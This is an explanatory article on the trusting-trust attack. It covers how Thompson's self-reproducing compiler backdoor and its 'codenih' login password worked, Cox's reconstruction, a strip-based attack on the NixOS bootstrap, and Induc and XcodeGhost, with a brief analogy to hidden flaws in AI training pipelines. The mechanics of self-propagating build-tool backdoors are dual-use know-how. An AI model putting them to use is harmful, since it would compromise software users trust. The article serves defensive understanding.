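# The trusting-trust compiler attack and the limits of source-level assurance

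## Source code, compilers and what an assurance claim rests on

The trusting-trust attack tampers with a compiler, the program that translates the source code programmers write into the code computers run. The altered compiler inserts hidden behaviour into other programs it builds, and it inserts the same alteration into later copies of itself. The source code of all these programs stays clean, so someone who reads every line finds nothing wrong. The attack is named after Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the printed version of the lecture that made it widely known. The attack matters beyond compilers because much security work consists of reading source code, or proving theorems about it, on the assumption that the running system matches it.

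### From source code to binary

Source code is the text of a program as people write and review it. The following function, in the programming language C, multiplies a number by ten:

```
long times10(long x) {
    long result = (x << 3) + (x << 1);
    return result;
}
```

`x << 3` shifts the binary digits of x three places to the left, which multiplies x by eight, and `x << 1` doubles x. Adding the two results gives ten times x. Anyone who knows C can check this in a few seconds. A complete program would need a few more lines to ask the user for a number, call `times10` and print the answer.

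No processor can run this text. Computers execute machine code, which Yan and Troccoli, in *Introduction to Assembly*, describe as a sequence of bytes that encode low-level operations such as handling data and reading or writing memory. Getting from one to the other takes several steps. The manual of GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, a widely used family of free compilers, lists up to four, always in the same order: preprocessing, compilation proper, assembly and linking. Preprocessing prepares the text, for instance by copying in declarations that many programs share. Compilation proper then turns the C text into assembly code, a readable notation for the processor's own instructions. For `times10` a compiler can produce these three lines:

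```
leaq (%rdi,%rdi), %rax
leaq (%rax,%rdi,8), %rax
ret
```

The names `%rdi` and `%rax` stand for registers, small storage slots inside the processor. The number x arrives in `%rdi`. The opening instruction puts x + x into `%rax`, the next one adds eight times x to that, and `ret` hands the result back to whatever part of the program asked for it. An assembler replaces each line with the bytes that the processor decodes. There are nine of them, in the usual hexadecimal notation:

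```
48 8d 04 3f   48 8d 04 f8   c3
```

These bytes go into an object file, which is still incomplete because the rest of the program calls functions for reading and printing that its author didn't write. Those functions are in libraries, collections of code that somebody else has usually already compiled. A linker joins the pieces. Course notes from Wellesley College say it resolves the references between object files and libraries and determines where the data goes. The linker produces the binary, the machine-readable file that a computer runs. Programmers rarely see any of this, because a single GCC command normally carries out all four steps. The programs involved are collectively called the toolchain.

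The nine bytes show why people review the C source rather than the binary. Processor designers meant `leaq` for calculating memory addresses, but the compiler uses it here because it does the right arithmetic quickly, and the two shifts in the source code no longer appear. Someone reading the binary has to undo choices like this throughout the program. Small changes are also easy to miss. Changing the byte `f8` to `b8`, a difference of one bit, makes the function multiply by six. A disassembler turns the bytes back into assembly code but cannot recover the author's comments. In his doctoral dissertation on the attack, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) judges repeated in-depth review of the binary impractical for a program as large as a production compiler.

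### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler is also a program, with its own source code and binary. The C compiler in Thompson's lecture was self-hosting, meaning that it was written in the language it compiled, so an older copy built each new one. Self-hosting is useful because the developers need to know only one language, any improvement in the code the compiler generates also speeds up the compiler, and compiling itself is a demanding test.

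GCC's build process includes that test as a routine check. An existing compiler builds a stage 1 compiler from the source code, stage 1 builds stage 2 from the same source code, and stage 2 builds stage 3. The build process then compares stages 2 and 3. According to GCC's installation guide, a mismatch normally means that the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly, which is potentially a serious bug. A match is much weaker evidence. Wheeler points out that a maliciously corrupted compiler can pass the comparison because both stages descend from the same original binary.

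If building a C compiler takes a C compiler, that original binary must have been produced another way. People have built first compilers in several ways. At MIT in 1962, Tim Hart and Mike Levin wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp and ran it in an existing Lisp interpreter, a program that executes source code directly, until the compiler could translate its own source. Niklaus Wirth reported that he wrote the first Pascal compiler in Fortran. Douglas McIlroy wrote a compiler-writing tool called TMG in its own language, translated it by hand on paper, and typed the resulting assembly code into a machine, though he still needed an assembler to process that code.

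Few people repeat any of this. Most download a ready-made compiler binary and use it to build the next one. GNU's *Bootstrapping*, a chapter on the software distribution Guix, says that every modern distribution depends on an opaque binary seed alongside its carefully signed source code, and compares this to a yoghurt recipe that calls for yoghurt. This bootstrap seed is the set of ready-made binaries from which a system's toolchain is first built. What today's compiler binary contains therefore depends on the older binary that built it as well as on its source code.

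### Backdoors, assurance and trust

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by an attacker. Wheeler calls the condition the trigger and the code that carries out the hidden act the payload. One of his examples comes from InterBase, a database server that Borland sold. Around 1994 a Borland developer added an account with the name "politically" and the password "correct". It gave complete control of the database, and customers could neither change its password nor delete it with the normal commands. Entering that name and password was the trigger, and the code that then gave the user control was the payload. The account was present in public releases from 1994 through 2001. Borland released the source code in July 2000, and outside developers found the account less than six months later. Jim Starkey, who had launched InterBase and left before the account was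 added, thought it was an innocent way to let one part of the software communicate with another, but anyone who learned the password could have used it.

The InterBase account survived years of ordinary use, and testing is poorly suited to finding hidden flaws like this. Suppose someone tampers with `times10` so that it gives a wrong answer for exactly one input. On a typical 64-bit Linux system, the input can take 2<sup>64</sup> values, about 18 billion billion. A machine testing a billion values per second would need about 585 years to try them all. People who worry about deliberate sabotage therefore want to inspect a program as well as test it.

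Anderson's *Security Engineering*, a standard textbook, defines assurance as an estimate of the likelihood that a system will not fail in a particular way. Many kinds of evidence can count towards that estimate, including who developed the system, how they developed it, and the record of bugs and breaches. In other words, assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property. The property has to be stated because a program may come with excellent evidence that it multiplies correctly and none that it keeps its users' numbers private.

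Evidence that a system has a property has to cover everything that could spoil that property. For security, engineers call this set of components the trusted computing base. The *Glossary* of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers, defines the term as the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. A wider usage includes every component whose failure or malicious behavior could break the system's security. This usage is the useful one for compilers, because a compiler can ruin a system's security even though it enforces no policy on the finished system and may never have been installed there.

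Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it will not fail. A bookkeeper who alone reconciles a company's accounts is trusted in this sense even before anyone knows whether she is honest. Similarly, anyone who runs a binary relies on the compiler that produced it, usually without having decided to, and that reliance is not evidence that the compiler is trustworthy. In *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler objects to relying on something that no one can independently check. He considers it a waste of time to complain about reliance itself, since nobody in a modern society can avoid it.

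### "We examined the source, so we know what the system does"

Many security evaluations rest on some version of this sentence. Wheeler observes that they examine source code on the assumption that it accurately represents the program that the computer runs. Spelled out, the inference needs three links:

- The source code is good: it specifies the behaviour that people want and nothing harmful besides.
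- The binary matches the source code.
- The machine runs that binary, and runs it correctly.

Reviewers spend nearly all their effort on whether the source code is good, and this can catch attacks. In 2003 an unknown attacker tried to add a backdoor to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with two new lines of source code. The lines contained a single equals sign where a reader would expect a double one. In C, a double equals sign compares two values, while a single one overwrites the first with the second, so what looked like a harmless check actually changed a value. The project's change-tracking tools flagged a discrepancy, and the developers who then read the lines quickly recognised an attempted attack, because the backdoor was visible in the source code.

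A binary corresponds to its source code if it does what the source code specifies and nothing else. Wheeler's formal definition adds the condition that the environment in which the binary runs behaves correctly, so machine faults don't count as failures of correspondence. Correspondence can fail even when the source code is flawless. The Induc virus, which researchers discovered in 2009, modified installations of the Delphi compiler so that every program they built carried the infection. Programmers could not have found the infection by reading their own source code. Correspondence can also fail without an attacker. Wheeler recounts that in 2016 developers found that an update of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 was adding telemetry calls, which report on a program's use, to the programs it compiled, by default and with little documentation.

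Problems can also arise after a correct build. Someone may replace the finished file before it reaches the user, or the processor may not work as specified. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor called A2. Wheeler notes that a single employee at a chip factory could make the alteration, which needs as little as one logic gate, an elementary circuit that chips contain by the millions or billions. The alteration takes effect only after an unlikely sequence of events, so ordinary testing would probably miss it.

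The claim depends on all three links holding, which limits what source review can achieve. If a reviewer is 99% sure that the source code is good, 90% sure that the binary matches it and 99.9% sure of the machine, the probability that all three hold is at most 90%, the smallest of these figures. It can be as low as 88.9% if the possible failures never coincide. If another year of source review raises the 99% to 99.99%, the maximum stays at 90% and the minimum rises by about one percentage point. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain because sabotage does not occur at a steady, measurable rate. An attacker looks for the link that has had the least attention, which for most software is unlikely to be source code that many people read.

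The obvious way to strengthen the middle link is to compile the source code again and compare the result with the original binary. If the compiler gives the same output every time, this exposes a file that somebody swapped after the build. But if the compiler used for the check carries the same corruption as the one that built the original, the two binaries match and both are bad. The natural next step is to inspect the compiler's source code, and Thompson explained in his lecture why that also fails.

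People make similar claims about artificial intelligence, with training data and training code in place of source code and a trained model in place of the binary. A trained model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine what the model does with its input. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them gradually so that the model's output fits a large body of examples (the training data) or scores better on some measure of success. The training pipeline is everything that produces the weights: the data, the code, the software libraries, the hardware and any helper models, such as one that filters the data or grades the new model's answers. A developer who examines the training data and code and concludes from them how the model will behave relies on the rest of the pipeline much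 as a reviewer of source code relies on a compiler.

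## How Thompson's compiler backdoor works

The idea is about nine years older than Thompson's lecture. According to Wheeler, two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, published the first description in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). Multics was an operating system that let many users share one large computer. The Air Force wanted evidence that Multics needed stronger security before the Pentagon relied on it. Karger and Schell worked on the evaluation from March 1972 to June 1973.

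Karger and Schell broke into the system and left backdoors, which they called trap doors. The best place to hide one was the binary of a system program, because a change there doesn't show in the source code. But recompiling the program replaces the altered binary with a clean one. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), which reprints their report with a commentary, describes how they ran into this problem. They first put a backdoor in a routine called `del_dir_tree`, then noticed that programmers were about to modify and recompile that routine for the next release. So they moved the backdoor to another routine, `check$device_name`, where a caller who supplied the right 72-bit password could read or change any word in the most protected part of the system.

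Karger and Schell described a compiler backdoor for Multics that would survive recompilation, but they didn't carry out the attack. Most of the protected core of Multics was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An attacker could alter the compiler so that it recognised modules of the core and added a backdoor to their binaries, while leaving the extra code out of the printed listing. The altered compiler could also recognise its own source code and carry the alteration over whenever someone recompiled it. Karger and Schell thought this attack would cost perhaps five times as much as their others. One of those, the backdoor in `check$device_name`, took 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time. According to the history site Multicians, Karger and Schell's report covers the compiler backdoor in only a few lines.

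Thompson read about the attack and built a version for Unix, the operating system he had developed with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs. By the time of the lecture he could no longer identify his source, so he credited an "unknown Air Force document" and asked for a better reference. Karger and Schell gave him a new copy of the document, and he corrected the citation in a reprint. Ritchie had publicly described Thompson's version before the lecture, in *Joy of reproduction* (1982), a post on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. He noted there that all the source code stayed clean.

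### A program that prints itself

To survive recompilation, the backdoor has to put a copy of itself into the next compiler. Thompson therefore began the lecture with a puzzle from his college days, which was to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Programmers now call such a program a quine. A quine can't simply store its full source as text and print it, because that text is part of the source and would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end.

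The solution is to use one piece of text twice. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the language Go, explains the method in the article in which he also published Thompson's original code, *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The program stores its own text, with a marker at the place where that text has to be repeated. Two lines in the language Python are enough:

```
s = 's = {!r}\nprint(s.format(s))'
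print(s.format(s))
```

The first line assigns the text between the quotation marks to `s`. That text is the program itself, with `\n` for the line break and the marker `{!r}` where the quoted text belongs. The second line uses `format` to replace the marker with a copy of `s`, written as it appears in the source code, including the quotation marks, and prints the result. This avoids the regress because the stored text contains only a short marker in place of a copy of itself.

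Such programs have two properties that Thompson needed: another program can easily write them, and they can carry any amount of extra code, which in the attack is the backdoor. If a programmer adds a line to both the example above and the text in `s`, the output will include that line too.

### A number that is only in the binary

The next part of the lecture involves no trickery at all. C programmers write `\n` inside a text to mean "start a new line", and the compiler has to replace those two characters with the number that represents a new line, which is 10 in the usual character code. Slightly simplified, the part of the compiler's source code that did this looked as follows:

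```
c = next();
if (c != '\\') return c;
c = next();
if (c == '\\') return '\\';
if (c == 'n')  return '\n';
```

Here `next()` fetches the next character, and `'\\'` is how C programmers write a single backslash. The last line handles a backslash followed by an n by returning `'\n'`, so it defines a new line as a new line. The number 10 appears nowhere in this code, but the code still works because the older compiler that translates it already replaces `'\n'` with 10. The new compiler's binary therefore contains the 10, and it will put the 10 into the next compiler it builds.

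As Cox explains, the circular line `return '\n'` doesn't compile at first, because no existing compiler can handle `'\n'` yet. The programmer supplies the number once by writing `return 10`, builds and installs the compiler, and then changes the source code to `return '\n'`. Thompson used the vertical tab, `\v`, whose code is 11, and said that this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

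A compiler binary can therefore contain a fact that is missing from its current source code, and pass it on through any number of rebuilds. In this case the fact is harmless and anyone can look it up. Thompson then had the compiler "learn" something else in the same way.

### Two triggers

In Thompson's simplified version, a routine called `compile` handles the source code one line at a time. He added two tests at the start of it:

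```
compile(char *s) {
    if (match(s, "pattern1")) { compile("bug1"); return; }
    if (match(s, "pattern2")) { compile("bug2"); return; }
    ...
}
```

The first pattern matches a line in `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. When the compiler reaches that line, it compiles different code in its place, and the resulting `login` accepts either the user's real password or one that Thompson chose. With this pattern alone, anyone glancing through the compiler's source code would see the attack. The second pattern lets the attack persist after it is removed from the source. It matches the compiler's own source code, and the compiler substitutes a self-printing program that puts both patterns into the new binary.

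The attacker compiles the altered source code only once, using the ordinary compiler, then installs the resulting binary and restores the original source. When somebody rebuilds the compiler from that clean source, the installed binary recognises the source and inserts both tests into the new compiler. When somebody rebuilds `login`, the resulting program accepts the extra password.

### The code from 1975

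Thompson's figures were simplifications, and for decades nobody asked him for the real program. In March 2023 he told an audience in California that nobody had asked and that he still had the code. Cox saw the recording that September, wrote to him, and received a file called `nih.a`, short for "not invented here". A copy had been public since July, unnoticed among files from old tapes that Ritchie had given to a Unix archive in 1997. The timestamps inside the file are from 19 June 1975.

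The attack consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script. It edits the text of the source code, though Cox had expected it to work on a complicated representation deep inside the compiler. The C compiler command of the time (source file `cc.c`) did the preprocessing, and Thompson's change makes it call a routine named `codenih` after reading each line of source code. If the line is one of a few that Thompson chose, the routine appends code to it. The rest of the compiler then translates the longer line as usual.

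The line for `login` is `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, which encrypts the password the user typed so that the program can compare it with the stored one. The added code checks whether the user typed "codenih" and, if so, changes the values the program is about to compare so that the comparison succeeds.

Recognising the compiler takes more care, because an ordinary line could occur in many programs. Thompson used three lines that have to appear in order:

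1. `av[4] = "-P";` is distinctive, and the routine only makes a note of having seen it.
2. `while(getline()) {` begins the loop that reads the source code. The routine adds a call to `codenih` here, but only if the distinctive line came earlier.
3. Near the end of the program, the compiler writes out its remaining output. Here the routine adds a call to a second routine, `repronih`.

Once all three have appeared, `repronih` adds the source code of both routines to the end of `cc.c`. It works like the Python example. An array called `nihstr` holds the attack's source code as a list of numbers, one per character, with a percent sign marking where that list belongs. The routine prints the text before the mark, then the entire text as numbers, then the text after the mark. Everywhere else in the code, Thompson wrote the percent sign as its octal character number, 045, so that the text would contain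 only one percent sign. The script converts the text to numbers and pastes them in for the first time.

Thompson also made `codenih` do nothing when a programmer asked the compiler to stop after preprocessing and show the result, since that output would have revealed the added lines. In *Need trojan horse info*, Plotnick reports finding an archived copy of Ritchie's post, which also mentions this precaution.

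Cox ran this on an emulator for the Sixth Edition of Unix, from the mid-1970s. He copied the compiler's source file to `ccevil.c`, added Thompson's changes to the copy by hand, and then compared the output of different builds.

| Source code | Compiler that built it | Size of the new compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (`cc.c`) | Clean | 10,724 bytes |
| Altered (`ccevil.c`) | Clean | 12,918 bytes |
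| Clean (`cc.c`) | Backdoored | 12,918 bytes |

The last row shows the attack working, because compiling clean source code produced a compiler with 2,194 extra bytes. The two larger files differed slightly because each contained the name of its source file, but they matched exactly after another rebuild from `cc.c`. Cox then installed the backdoored compiler and used it to rebuild first the compiler and then `login`, both from clean source code. He could then log in as root, the administrator account, with the password "codenih".

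Cox wrote a version for Go to show that the trick doesn't depend on the compilers of the 1970s. The Go compiler also reads source code in a single place, and his change adds a step just before it. That step looks for a program that prints "hello, world" and makes it print "backdoored!" instead. It also looks for the compiler's own reading routine and inserts itself there, reproducing its source code by using one piece of text twice, as the quine does. Cox installed the altered compiler, removed his changes from the source code, and confirmed with his version-control tool that it was clean. When he rebuilt the compiler from that source, the new one still had the backdoor.

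### The group that took the compiler

Thompson's lecture doesn't make clear whether he ever released the compiler. In *Viral Unix Compiler*, a message to a Unix history list, Wilson (2000) guessed that Thompson left this unclear on purpose, since his point was that people have to trust programmers as well as code. The ambiguity allowed rumours to spread, and some have appeared in serious accounts.

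PWB, another group at Bell Labs, took a copy of the compiler. Douglas McIlroy, a Bell Labs colleague, recalled in 2021 that a vigilant person at PWB had spotted an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and grabbed it. Thompson has said that he arranged for somebody to "steal" it and then watched whether they would find the backdoor. After comparing many tellings, Cox concludes that PWB's `login` program eventually acquired the backdoor too.

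A mistake then drew attention to the compiler. According to Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, the compiler grew by one byte when the group recompiled it and by another when they recompiled it again. They experimented with it until they broke the self-copying part. Thompson's bug had added one more zero byte to the end of a stored text with each generation. Cox works out that this text must have been `nihstr`, the array with the attack's source code. He also points out that the binary must have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild, rather than one byte each time, because Unix then rounded binary sizes up to an even number. The surviving code doesn't have the bug, and Thompson did not keep the version that did.

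People who were there disagree about how much the group understood. Thompson isn't sure that they ever realised what was going on. McIlroy was impressed that they found the backdoor without looking for it. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, Linderman (2021) recalls that a colleague, Larry Wehr, ran `nm`, which lists the names of the routines in a binary, and saw a reference to one that wasn't in the source code. If he is right, somebody at PWB had direct evidence that the binary and its source code didn't match, but he was writing from memory more than forty years later. It is also unclear how the group broke the self-copying. According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, they did so by accident when they recompiled the compiler from assembly code, but Thompson's message doesn't include this detail.

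On any of these versions, Wheeler is wrong to write that the attack "was never detected". The group noticed that the compiler was behaving oddly and ended up with a clean one, even if they never worked out why it had misbehaved. The surviving code, which Cox published, changes only `login` and the compiler, so it doesn't support Wheeler's other claim that Thompson's demonstration subverted the disassembler to hide the added code. Thompson may have had another version that did more.

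The opposite rumour is that the backdoor escaped. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, repeats reports that a doctored `login` reached the research company BBN, where someone used it to log in over the network as "kt". Thompson told Cox that it could not have got there. Cox adds that the story doesn't fit the code, which provides an extra password for existing accounts and doesn't create a new login name. In every account of the PWB episode that he found, the compiler went no further than that group. The source code of the attack did leave Bell Labs, on Ritchie's tapes, but it can't infect anything until somebody installs it.

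### How changes to the source code can break the attack

Thompson's program works only while a few lines of other people's source code stay unchanged, a weakness Wheeler calls fragility. The trigger may fail to fire when the attacker wants it to, or fire when he doesn't, and the payload may fail even if the trigger works.

The code from 1975 shows how easily an edit to the source can break the attack. If a programmer renames the variable `pwbuf` in `login`, the line no longer matches the text the compiler looks for, so the next `login` will be clean, although the compiler still has its backdoor. Rewriting the line `av[4] = "-P";` in the compiler does more damage to the attack, because the backdoored compiler will fail to recognise its own source code and the next compiler will be clean.

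A partial match could be worse still for the attacker. If only the third of the three lines has changed, the compiler will add a call to `codenih` but not the routine itself. The linker would then report an error because `codenih` is missing, and the programmer would have good reason to search for it.

The backdoor also depended on the Unix release. Cox found that Thompson's code doesn't work on the Fifth Edition, from June 1974. That release's compiler preprocessed a file only if it began with the character `#`, and its own source file didn't, so the backdoor could not copy itself.

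Wheeler warns against relying on ordinary maintenance to remove such a backdoor, because an attacker can include many narrow triggers aimed at different parts of the compiler and at several target programs. If some triggers fail, another may still let the attacker back into the system to install a fresh set. Programmers who notice the backdoor malfunctioning may mistake it for an ordinary compiler bug and change their own code to avoid it.

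To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each new release has a 10% chance of changing the lines that a given trigger needs. A single trigger then survives ten releases with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. With three such triggers, each able to reinsert the whole attack, the probability that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − 0.35)<sup>3</sup>, or about 73%. This assumes that the triggers fail independently, which overstates the attacker's chances, since a thorough rewrite of the compiler could disable all three at once. Each extra trigger may also fire in the wrong program, and Wheeler expects attackers to limit the number of triggers for fear of discovery.

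### Thompson's moral

Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" and that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you from using untrusted ..."

His program fully supports the warning about source code. A compiler can contain a backdoor even when it has just been rebuilt from clean source code, which many people would take as proof that it is clean. In Cox's run, the source code of the compiler and of `login` was clean and he had rebuilt both programs, but the administrator account still accepted "codenih". Reading the source code more carefully would not have revealed the backdoor. The attack took one programmer only about 120 lines, and he needed to know only where the compiler reads and writes text.

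Thompson's advice to trust only code that you "totally create" yourself is harder to justify. A programmer who wrote her own `login` would still have got the backdoor if her source included the line that Thompson's compiler looks for. To be protected, she would also have to create the compiler and everything used to build it, which hardly anyone has ever done alone. Thompson showed that reading source code isn't enough to justify trust, but he didn't show that creating everything yourself is the only way to justify it. People might also learn something from examining the binary.

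Thompson's backdoored compiler binary was a fifth larger than a clean one. It also contained the attack's source code, including the password, as readable text, because the self-copying part needs that code. A more careful attacker could disguise the text, but Thompson's program doesn't show how well that would work. The size difference helps only a defender who has a clean compiler for comparison, since rebuilding with the suspect compiler produces another file of the same size, 12,918 bytes. Wheeler's countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, gets around this by using a second, independent compiler.

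Thompson's demonstration is also little evidence of how likely such attacks are. An attacker must first get the altered binary installed. Cox used the administrator's password to do that, while Thompson's neighbours took his compiler themselves. In 2023, Thompson was asked whether he had a backdoor in every copy of GCC and Linux, and he said he had none. Cox thinks attackers today have far easier options because so many people download and run unchecked code from strangers.

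Thompson told his audience that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler, a loader or microcode (the instructions built into a processor). He predicted that backdoors would be harder to detect in lower-level programs. He did not demonstrate this, since his own attack went no lower than the C compiler.

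## Other build tools that can carry the attack

To carry Thompson's attack, a build tool has to put the payload into other programs and into its own replacement. The assembler that Thompson mentioned can do both, because it produces the machine code of every program it assembles, including the next assembler. So can the loader he mentioned, if he meant the linker, which Unix programmers then also called a loader. Microcode could keep altering programs without copying itself, because it is part of the processor and rebuilding the software doesn't replace it. Thompson thought that a well-installed microcode bug would be "almost impossible to detect".

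These tools all translate, join or execute code. David Maynor suggested at a security conference in 2004 that other trusted build tools could carry the attack, but he didn't carry one out. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026), Malka, Sharma and colleagues did, using `strip`, a small utility that doesn't read source code or generate machine code from it. They believe theirs is the first documented attack of this kind to run through the whole bootstrap of a Linux distribution in real use.

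### How the strip attack works

A newly linked binary usually contains information it doesn't need to run, including the names of its routines. Programmers use these names to find bugs, and `nm`, the program Wehr reportedly ran at PWB, lists them. `strip` deletes this information, which makes the file smaller.

`strip` is useful to an attacker because its job is to rewrite finished binaries. A C compiler can corrupt only the programs it compiles, whereas `strip` works on binaries compiled from any language, and some distributions run it on almost everything they ship.

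Malka and colleagues chose NixOS, a Linux distribution with a written recipe for building each package. Its bootstrap seed consists of about twenty prebuilt programs, including a C compiler, `strip` and basic utilities for copying and unpacking files. The bootstrap uses them to build a new toolchain from source in several stages, ending with a standard environment in which all other packages are built. By default, each recipe unpacks the source code, configures it, builds it and installs the result. A clean-up phase then runs `strip` on the new binaries.

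The attacker in this scenario can replace one program in the seed but can't change any source code or recipe. He might break into the computer that publishes the seed, for example, or talk the maintainers into accepting a new one. He replaces `strip` with a version that has a payload attached. The payload runs first and then hands over to the genuine `strip`, which works as usual. During the bootstrap, this happens:

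1. The compiler builds a new `strip` from clean source code. At this point the new binary is clean too.
2. The clean-up phase runs the old `strip` on the new binary, and the old one attaches the payload.
3. A later stage uses the new `strip`, which does the same to its own successor.

The `strip` in the finished standard environment therefore contains the payload, although that environment no longer refers to any file in the seed. Other programs also receive the payload during the clean-up phase, but it spreads to further files only from a program named `strip`. In the experiment, the payload printed "You've been pwned!" whenever somebody ran an affected program. It printed nothing during builds, so that the extra line wouldn't make a package's own tests fail. A real attacker could use the payload to steal passwords instead.

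This design avoids much of the fragility of Thompson's version, which relied on finding particular lines of source code. The altered `strip` never reads source code, so programmers can rewrite `strip` or any of its targets without disturbing the attack. It doesn't need a self-printing program either, because it can copy its own bytes into the next binary. It does need the distribution to keep running `strip` on new copies of `strip`. Compiling with a second compiler doesn't expose the attack if the altered `strip` then processes the result.

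### Three conditions for self-reproduction

Malka and colleagues set out three conditions that a tool has to meet if it is to carry the attack from one generation to the next:

- The bootstrap has to trust the tool before building it from source. In practice, the tool is in the seed.
- An old copy of the tool has to modify a newly built copy.
- The modified copy has to do the same job in later builds.

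They then looked for other candidates among the nearly forty utilities that the standard build phases of NixOS call by name. They checked the list by tracing the build of a minimal package. The table shows the results for four kinds of tool.

| Tool | Usual job | Trusted before it is rebuilt | Old copy modifies new copy | New copy does the same later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strip` | Deletes unneeded data from binaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
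| `patchelf` | Changes where a binary looks for its libraries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `cp`, `install` | Copy finished files into place | Yes | Depends on the package | Depends on the package |
| `make` | Runs the commands that build a package | Yes | No | No |

`patchelf` is as good a carrier as `strip`, because the clean-up phase also runs it on new binaries, including a new `patchelf`. The case for `cp` and `install` is weaker. `cp` normally copies files unchanged, but a corrupted version could add a payload. When NixOS rebuilds the package that contains both utilities, an old `install` copies the new `install` into place. Whether this happens elsewhere depends on the installation commands each package uses, so Malka and colleagues call the two tools plausible carriers. They built a working attack only for `strip`.

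A corrupted `make` might be able to carry the attack, although Malka and colleagues rule it out because its usual job doesn't include rewriting finished binaries. It starts the commands that build the next `make`, so it could also run one more command that alters the result. They exclude `tar` and `xz`, which unpack source code, for the same reason, and that exclusion is also open to question. A corrupted `tar` could change the source code of the next `tar` while unpacking it, and the published archive would still be clean. Nobody has shown that such attacks would work in NixOS, and they might be easier to notice. Still, a tool's access to files is a better guide to what an attacker could make it do than its normal behaviour is, so any program that can write to its successor's files during a build is a possible carrier.

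The trusted computing base of a build includes much more than the compiler. A defender could examine every instruction in a compiler binary and still get corrupted programs if one utility in a twenty-program seed is bad.

### What happened when they rebuilt NixOS

To measure how far the payload would spread, Malka and colleagues altered the one copy of `strip` in the seed and built the NixOS graphical installer, a complete system with a desktop and ordinary applications. Every package built successfully. The finished installer contained 1,199 package outputs (a single package can have several) and took up 6.16 gigabytes.

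It also contained 3,799 programs that a user can start, and 3,791 of these would run from the command line. When Malka and colleagues ran them, 3,790 printed the message. These included `sudo`, which lets a user act as administrator, and programs written in C, C++, Rust and Go. The exception was the web browser Firefox, whose recipe turns stripping off, so the corrupted tool never altered it.

Firefox's escape suggests a simple way to break this chain. If the recipe for `strip` also turned stripping off, the first rebuilt copy would stay clean, and so would everything it processed later. An attacker who expected this could corrupt `patchelf` instead, or both tools.

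Malka and colleagues also ran NixOS's functional tests for its graphical installer, which start a full virtual machine and imitate a user opening applications or installing the system from scratch. No test failed. This is good evidence that the payload didn't interfere with normal work, but the payload did very little, and one that did more would have more chances to break something. Such tests also aren't designed to detect a program that does everything it should and something extra.

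Malka and colleagues acknowledge most of the experiment's limits. The prototype works on ordinary programs for one family of processors and can't yet infect shared libraries, though they regard these restrictions as a matter of convenience. Other Linux distributions have different bootstraps, and some may not run `strip` by default, so the same program might not work there. The general method should work wherever an old copy of a tool processes a new one.

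They also made the prototype easy to find. It prints a message, labels its own code inside each binary and infects everything it can. They suggest that a real attacker would keep the payload mostly dormant and pass it only from one `strip` to the next until it reached its target, perhaps years later. This is plausible, but they tested only one bootstrap of one version of NixOS. In practice, the infection would presumably carry over if the maintainers built a new seed with infected tools, but a seed from a clean source would end it.

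Malka and colleagues assumed that the attacker could replace the original file in NixOS with the altered one, which might well be the hardest part for a real attacker.

### Attacks on real build tools

Several attackers have corrupted the way programs are built. Such an attack is comparable to Thompson's if the payload comes back when people rebuild the software, and the tools that build it, from clean source code.

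The Induc virus of 2009 comes closest. Wheeler writes that it modified the Delphi compiler, but the companies that analysed it found the change in a library. According to Kaspersky Lab (2009), when somebody ran an infected program on a computer with Delphi 4 to 7, the virus compiled an altered version of the library file SysConst and then deleted the altered source code. Practically every Delphi project uses this library, so programs built afterwards contained the virus. A reader confirmed in a comment on the security site DShield that the library's original source file contained no extra code after an infection.

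Programmers then unknowingly passed the virus to their users. eWeek's *Security Researchers Find Virus Targeting Delphi Programs* reports that the chat program QIP was among those infected and that the security company Sophos received more than 3,000 different samples. According to Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009), the virus spread unnoticed for several months because it did no damage. In *Win32/Induc.C*, Lipovský (2011) found no harmful payload in the second version either, but the third, which appeared in August 2011, downloaded other malicious programs, including one that stole passwords. He also notes that the original virus seemed to be influenced by Thompson's lecture.

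Induc reproduced itself through builds of clean source code, but less directly than Thompson's compiler, which corrupts the next compiler while compiling it. Somebody first had to run an infected program on a computer with Delphi, and that program then corrupted the library. Induc left the compiler itself unchanged. A programmer could clean Delphi by restoring the original library file and then rebuild her programs, which would not have helped against Thompson's compiler.

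XcodeGhost, in 2015, affected far more people and didn't reproduce itself. Xcode is Apple's package of tools for writing iPhone and Mac software. According to *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, an analysis by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, somebody added a malicious object file to copies of the Xcode installer and uploaded them to a file-sharing service run by the Chinese company Baidu. When developers compiled apps with these copies, the linker added the malicious file to each app, even though the developers' own source code was clean.

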